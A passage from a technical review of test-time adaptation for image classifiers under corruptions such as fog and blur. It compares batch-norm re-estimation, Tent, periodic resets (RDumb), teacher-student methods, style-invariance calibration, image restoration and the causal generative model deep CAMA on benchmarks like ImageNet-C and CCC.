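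For an ordinary ResNet-50, re-estimating the batch normalization statistics lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 62.2 when the statistics came from all the images with the same corruption and severity. The mCE fell to 65.0 with batches of eight images, and to 71.4 with a single image if the training statistics kept some weight. Re-estimation also helped networks trained with augmentation, lowering the mCE from 65.3 to 51.0 for a network trained with AugMix and from 53.6 to 45.4 for one trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment. Much of the accuracy these networks lost therefore came from features that were badly scaled but still usable.

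The method works only if the images in a batch share a corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, the method raised accuracy only from 38.9% to 39.1%. The tail definition leaves out how corrupted images are grouped in time. Fog in 1% of a camera's images could mean one foggy image in every hundred, or three and a half days of continuous fog in a year. The probability is the same, but a network can adapt to the fog only in the second case.

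Re-estimation also barely helped a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs, whose mCE went from 51.7 to 51.6. The same architecture trained only on ImageNet improved from 66.6 to 56.7. Pretraining on so many photographs had apparently already removed the mismatch in means and variances. Vision transformers and ConvNeXt networks usually have no batch-normalisation layers, so the method does not apply to them.

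The effect of re-estimation varies widely between corruptions. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, where re-estimation raised average accuracy from 57.5% to 78.0%. Accuracy under low contrast rose from 33.9% to 86.9%, as one would expect if the main problem is scaling, but accuracy under JPEG compression fell from 73.1% to 71.4%.

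A batch dominated by one class can do much more damage. If a feature that responds to feathers averages 2 over all images and 5 over birds, a batch of birds has a mean of 5, and subtracting it removes the evidence that these are birds. Zhang, Li and colleagues saw this effect on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, using a network trained on the photographs. They re-estimated the network's statistics and averaged its predictions over each image and its mirror image. This worked well when the classes were mixed, but when the images arrived grouped by class, accuracy was 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unadapted network.

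Their remedy, PORTAL, has a person label a few images and uses the labels to choose a prediction method for each batch. It scored 51.3% on the grouped images, which prevented the damage but was barely better than leaving the network unchanged. On CIFAR-10-C, it used about 612 labels and scored 79.3%, slightly below the 79.7% from always adapting. The labels seem most useful as protection for a developer who cannot predict the order in which images will arrive.

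### Tent and the collapse of entropy minimisation

Mummadi and colleagues had shown that retraining only the scales and offsets recovers much of the accuracy lost to blur, but they needed labelled images. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adjust the same parameters without labels by making the network's predictions more confident. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

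H(p) = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c.

With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. For each batch, Tent re-estimates μ and σ, makes its predictions, and then adjusts γ and β by one step to lower the average entropy. The adjustment takes effect from the next batch. γ and β make up less than 1% of the network's parameters.

Tent is based on the reasoning that confident predictions are more often right and that corruption makes predictions less confident. On ImageNet-C, Tent raised a ResNet-50's accuracy to 56.0%, compared with 50.1% for re-estimation alone. In one early failure, Tent lowered the accuracy of a network trained on handwritten digits from 28.7% to 20.2% on photographed house numbers.

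However, a network can have low entropy and still be wrong. One that assigns a probability of 1 to "lorry" for every image has an entropy of zero. If a network gives an image of a bus in fog a probability of 0.7 for "lorry" and 0.3 for "bus", lowering the entropy raises the probability of "lorry". Because all images share γ and β, the same update can also make the network more likely to classify other vehicles in fog as lorries. Each such error makes the next one more likely. If the fog then turns to rain, the network starts adapting to the rain from parameters fitted to its mistakes in fog.

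The first tests could show little about how adaptation methods perform over long use, because researchers restored the original network before each new corruption. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a longer test called Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC). Every image has two corruptions, and one grows stronger as the other fades. Each run has 7.5 million images, with corruption strengths chosen to keep an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy about the same throughout. *RDumb* defines collapse as performing worse than the network without adaptation.

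| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Re-estimated statistics | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb (periodic resets) | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Re-estimation on its own does not collapse, because it starts afresh with each batch and cannot accumulate errors. CoTTA collapsed even though it continually resets a small random share of the weights to their original values. EATA skips uncertain and repetitive predictions and penalises changes to the original weights. It remained effective with ResNet-50, but with a vision transformer it scored 38.5% on CCC-Medium, below the 42.0% achieved without adaptation.

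RDumb keeps EATA's way of selecting predictions but drops the penalty, and it restores the original network every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. With the vision transformer it reached 50.2%. Resets work because adaptation is fast and decay is slow. On the corruptions used for tuning, accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images. The exact interval is not critical. Resetting every 500 or 2,000 steps gave nearly the same accuracy in the tuning runs. EATA was marginally better on two of the nine architectures compared. Still, a method that regularly discards what it has learned should be easy to beat, so Press and colleagues reasonably take the result as evidence against the more elaborate designs.

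They also looked for a warning sign that accuracy was about to collapse. In a small theoretical model, entropy minimisation makes the weights grow without limit. The weights of a real network grew too, but they grew rapidly only after accuracy had collapsed.

### Alternatives to the fixed reset

Several methods, CoTTA among them, try to avoid collapse with two copies of the network. The student learns from the teacher's predictions, and the teacher's weights follow the student's as a moving average:

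θ_teacher ← βθ_teacher + (1 − β)θ_student.

Here β is a number just below 1, typically 0.999, and not the offset in the normalisation layer. After n steps, the original weights make up a share βⁿ of the teacher. With β = 0.999, that share is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past versions of the student, including their errors.

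Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, therefore froze the teacher (β = 1). They used five long tests: CCC, and four shorter benchmarks repeated 20 times, two of which involve artistic styles and other changes of domain instead of corruptions. These are average accuracies:

| Method | Batches of 10 | Batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|
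| No adaptation | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Re-estimated statistics | 42.1% | 46.4% |
| Tent | 14.5% | 17.4% |
| EATA | 47.6% | 50.5% |
| RDumb | 46.2% | 53.3% |
| AdaContrast, moving teacher | 26.0% | 38.2% |
| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 48.8% | 50.4% |
| CoTTA, moving teacher | 16.9% | 42.7% |
| CoTTA, frozen teacher | 42.1% | 45.1% |

Across four teacher-student methods, the moving teacher ended at least a percentage point below the unadapted network in 21 of 40 cases, and the frozen teacher did so in three. But freezing the teacher can also lower accuracy. On the repeated ImageNet-C with batches of 64, CoTTA scored 52.8% with a moving teacher, the best result of any method in that test, and only 35.4% with a frozen one. When Sójka and colleagues extended the test to 100 repetitions, a slowly moving teacher that was ahead of the frozen one after 20 repetitions fell well behind it. Which design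 looks better therefore depends on how long the test runs, and developers rarely know how long a camera will run between resets.

One paper has directly challenged *RDumb*'s simple baseline of periodic resets. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) proposes PeTTA, which adapts more cautiously when the network drifts from its original state, and reports that PeTTA beat periodic resets at every interval tried. In the comparison by Sójka and colleagues, PeTTA beat *RDumb*'s baseline on CIFAR-10-C with batches of 64 (83.7% against 81.1%) but did much worse on CCC (13.4% against 37.0%). One likely reason the results disagree is that the PeTTA experiments added resets to a different adaptation method, RoTTA, which itself collapses on CCC.

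Newer methods also reset the network, but use its predictions to decide when. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets it when the entropy or distribution of the predictions drifts too far, and gained 2 to 3 points on CCC-Medium over resetting at fixed intervals. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) deals with images that arrive one at a time, so that each batch is too small to give useful statistics. Its method, OriTTA, uses the frozen classifier to work out where the features of each class should lie, and moves features that look reliable towards that point. It also stores one image per predicted class and reclassifies the stored images at intervals. If too many of them now receive the same label, the network is collapsing and OriTTA resets it.

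On ImageNet-C with single images in random order, OriTTA averaged 49.6% accuracy with a ResNet-50, compared with 46.9% for the next-best method and 24.1% for Tent. Adaptation was least reliable on fog, where Tent's accuracy was 1.5% and some recent methods collapsed in up to two thirds of 100 runs, while OriTTA never did. An average over a few runs can easily hide such failures.

Adaptation may matter less for newer architectures. On the repeated ImageNet-C, the best of eight teacher-student variants raised the accuracy of a ResNeXt-50 from 21.1% to 42.7%, but that of a vision transformer only from 39.8% to 43.5% and that of a small ConvNeXt from 29.1% to 33.4%. These figures are optimistic because Sójka and colleagues used the test labels to tune the step size. RDumb improved a vision transformer by more on CCC, about 8 points. DINOv3 has a gap of roughly 4 points on ImageNet-C, so adaptation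 can recover little on that benchmark.

### Style invariance and confidence

Training a network to be confident also makes its confidence a less reliable sign of when it is wrong. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the calibration error roughly tripled while Tent adapted a network to Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C. A road camera that adapts this way could therefore become less likely to warn the driver when it fails.

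Their method, SICL, replaces the network's stated confidence with a test of style invariance. It rests on a causal assumption: an image arises from content and style, which are independent, and only the content determines the label. A correct prediction should then survive a change of style. SICL takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature map in the first layer as the image's style, adds random noise to both, and rebuilds the features f as

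f′ = σ′(f − μ)/σ + μ′.

SICL changes the style of the image 20 times and counts how often the prediction stays the same. It also tests 20 copies that keep the style but have distorted content. If the prediction stays the same for these too, it probably doesn't depend on the content, so SICL lowers the confidence. For example, if the prediction stays the same for 18 of the 20 style changes and 4 of the 20 content changes, the confidence is (18/20) × (1 − 4/20) = 0.72.

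Nam and colleagues report that SICL's calibration error was 13 points lower than that of four other methods, on average over three benchmarks, five adaptation methods and three architectures. One of the four did extremely badly, which inflates this figure. Compared with the best of the four on each benchmark, SICL's error was between 2.5 and 8.3 points lower, which is still useful. SICL does not change the predictions, so accuracy stays the same. Its assumption is also doubtful for severe corruptions, because fog thick enough to hide a sign changes more than the picture's style.

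### Restoring the image first

Another response is to estimate how the picture would have looked without the corruption and to give that estimate to the unchanged classifier. For fog, one can solve the optical equation for the clear-air value:

J = [I − A(1 − t)]/t.

For the foggy sign 150 metres away, dividing by t = 0.05 brings the contrast of the letters back from 0.02 to 0.4, but it also multiplies the sensor noise by 20. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, the division raises it to 0.2, so the contrast is still twice the standard deviation of the noise.

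Restoration can still help, because the classifier learned from signs with a contrast near 0.4 and may ignore one of 0.02. What it cannot do is add evidence. If a program g computes the restored image from the corrupted image X alone, the information it carries about the label Y obeys

I(Y; g(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

This is the data-processing inequality. Some corruptions leave nothing to recover, as when motion blur completely averaged away the stripes in the earlier example.

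Restoring a corrupted image can make it look better but lead to worse classification. For example, a blurred digit on a number plate might, given the blur, be an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. A program that minimises the average squared error returns a faint mixture of the two, which looks poor. A program that must produce realistic plates returns a crisp digit. If it draws an 8 or a 3 in proportion to their probabilities, the result matches the true digit in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases, whereas always answering "8" from the blurred image would be right in 60%. The crisp image also removes the evidence that the digit was ambiguous, so the classifier can't take that into account.

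Small artifacts left after restoration can also affect a classifier, as the light JPEG compression in ImageNet-C affected a network trained with noise. Training a restoration program to reduce the classifier's errors therefore makes more sense than training it to produce images that look good.

Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) gave restoration a causal form in *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*. They altered handwritten digits by shifting them in one of eight directions, adding noise or inverting the contrast, without recording which alteration each digit had received. Several small networks, the experts, then competed to undo the alterations:

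1. Every expert produces its own repaired version of an altered digit.
2. Another network, trained to tell repaired digits from untouched ones, scores each version.
3. Only the expert with the best score learns from that digit.

An expert that is slightly better at undoing shifts to the left wins more of the digits shifted that way and improves on them, until each expert specialises in one alteration. A classifier trained on ordinary digits then recovered most of its accuracy on the repaired ones. The experts also worked on characters from other alphabets, which suggests they had learned to reverse the alterations and not just to draw digits.

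This is close to what the 2021 review proposes, but the experiment was an easy test of the method. Shifting or inverting a digit removes almost no information, and each image had only one alteration from a short list. Dense fog and long exposures destroy information, and they often occur with other corruptions. The scoring network also gives an expert a high score for producing a realistic digit, whether or not it is the correct one.

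### Inferring the cause with deep CAMA

Deep CAMA, short for causal manipulation augmented model, puts the causal graph inside the classifier. Zhang and colleagues built it on their graph from earlier, in which the label Y, the manipulation M and the other causes Z produce the image X. For handwriting, Y is the digit, Z the writer's style, and M something like a shift or added noise. The joint distribution is

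p(x, y, z, m) = p(y) p(z) p(m) p(x | y, z, m),

and a neural network, the generator, supplies the last factor. An ordinary classifier goes straight from image to label. Deep CAMA instead learns how images arise and works backwards.

Clean training images count as the result of an intervention that holds the manipulation at a null value, do(m = 0). Training tries to make these images and their labels as probable as possible, but the exact probability would require summing over every possible writing style. The model therefore maximises a lower bound on its logarithm:

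E_q[ln (p(x | y, z, m = 0) p(y) p(z) / q(z | x, y, m = 0))].

A second network, q, estimates the style from the image and its label. Since no arrow points to M, setting m = 0 and observing m = 0 give the same distribution here. The intervention matters when the training data contain a link between M and Y, because do(m) removes that link. Such a link would exist if, for example, writers tended to place their sevens off-centre.

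To classify a new image, deep CAMA first estimates the manipulation. For each possible label it then estimates a style, and computes how probable the image would be. Bayes' rule converts the results into probabilities for the labels:

p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y) / Σ_c p(y_c) p(x | y_c).

Suppose all digits are equally common. If an image is four times as probable under "7" as under "1", and its probability under every other digit is negligible, the model gives "7" a probability of 80%.

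The model adapts by fine-tuning on unlabelled images collected during use, along with the clean training data. Fine-tuning updates the two parts of the model that depend only on the manipulation M. One infers M from the image, and the other converts M into features for the generator. The parts that represent the digit and the writing style stay frozen. Tent, by contrast, adjusts parameters that affect every feature, including those that identify the object.

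The justification is modularity, the assumption that an intervention on one cause leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Shifting a digit to the left does not change what distinguishes a 7 from a 1, so the network has no need to relearn that distinction. However, modularity is an assumption about how images arise, and it does not guarantee that the network has learned the mechanism correctly. Training only on m = 0 gives it no examples of how other values of m affect an image. Real corruptions can also violate deep CAMA's assumption that M and Z are independent. In fog, for example, drivers switch on their headlights, so the manipulation changes other causes of the image.

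Zhang and colleagues shifted MNIST digits vertically or horizontally and reported the results only as curves. Without fine-tuning, Deep CAMA was only slightly more accurate than an ordinary network. Fine-tuning on unlabelled digits with the same shift brought a clear improvement, even with just 1% of the shifted test images. Fine-tuning on one direction did not harm accuracy on the other, whereas an ordinary network got worse at horizontal shifts after training on vertical ones. Under adversarial attacks, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 20 to 40 percentage points.

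Natural photographs were much harder to classify. Fully generative classifiers of this type got less than half of the clean CIFAR-10 images right, so the experiment used only two of the ten classes, airplanes and frogs. Deep CAMA classified 88.85% of the clean images correctly, against 95.60% for a convolutional network with twice as many channels. Deep CAMA was much more robust to adversarial attacks, and fine-tuning usually added another 5 to 8 points, though one strong attack defeated the fine-tuning too. The study did not test CIFAR-10 images with natural corruptions, so these results do not measure robustness to fog, blur or sensor noise.

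The graph has to be roughly right as well. In a further experiment on artificial numerical data, Zhang and colleagues swapped pairs of variables in the graph. Deep CAMA tolerated one swapped pair, but became significantly less robust as they swapped more.

Generative classifiers have since been applied to ImageNet. *Your Diffusion Model Is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) showed that a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, can classify photographs by how well it reconstructs them under each label. The diffusion model is a stronger generator than the one that limited deep CAMA on CIFAR-10, but it has no separate variable for the corruption and no part that can adapt to the corruption alone. No classifier with deep CAMA's full causal structure seems to have worked at this scale. One obstacle is computation, because with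 1,000 classes and ten sampled styles for each, Bayes' rule would need 10,000 evaluations of the generator per photograph, while an ordinary network needs a single pass. The harder problem is probably learning to separate differences caused by the object from those caused by a corruption such as fog when the training photographs aren't annotated with their causes.
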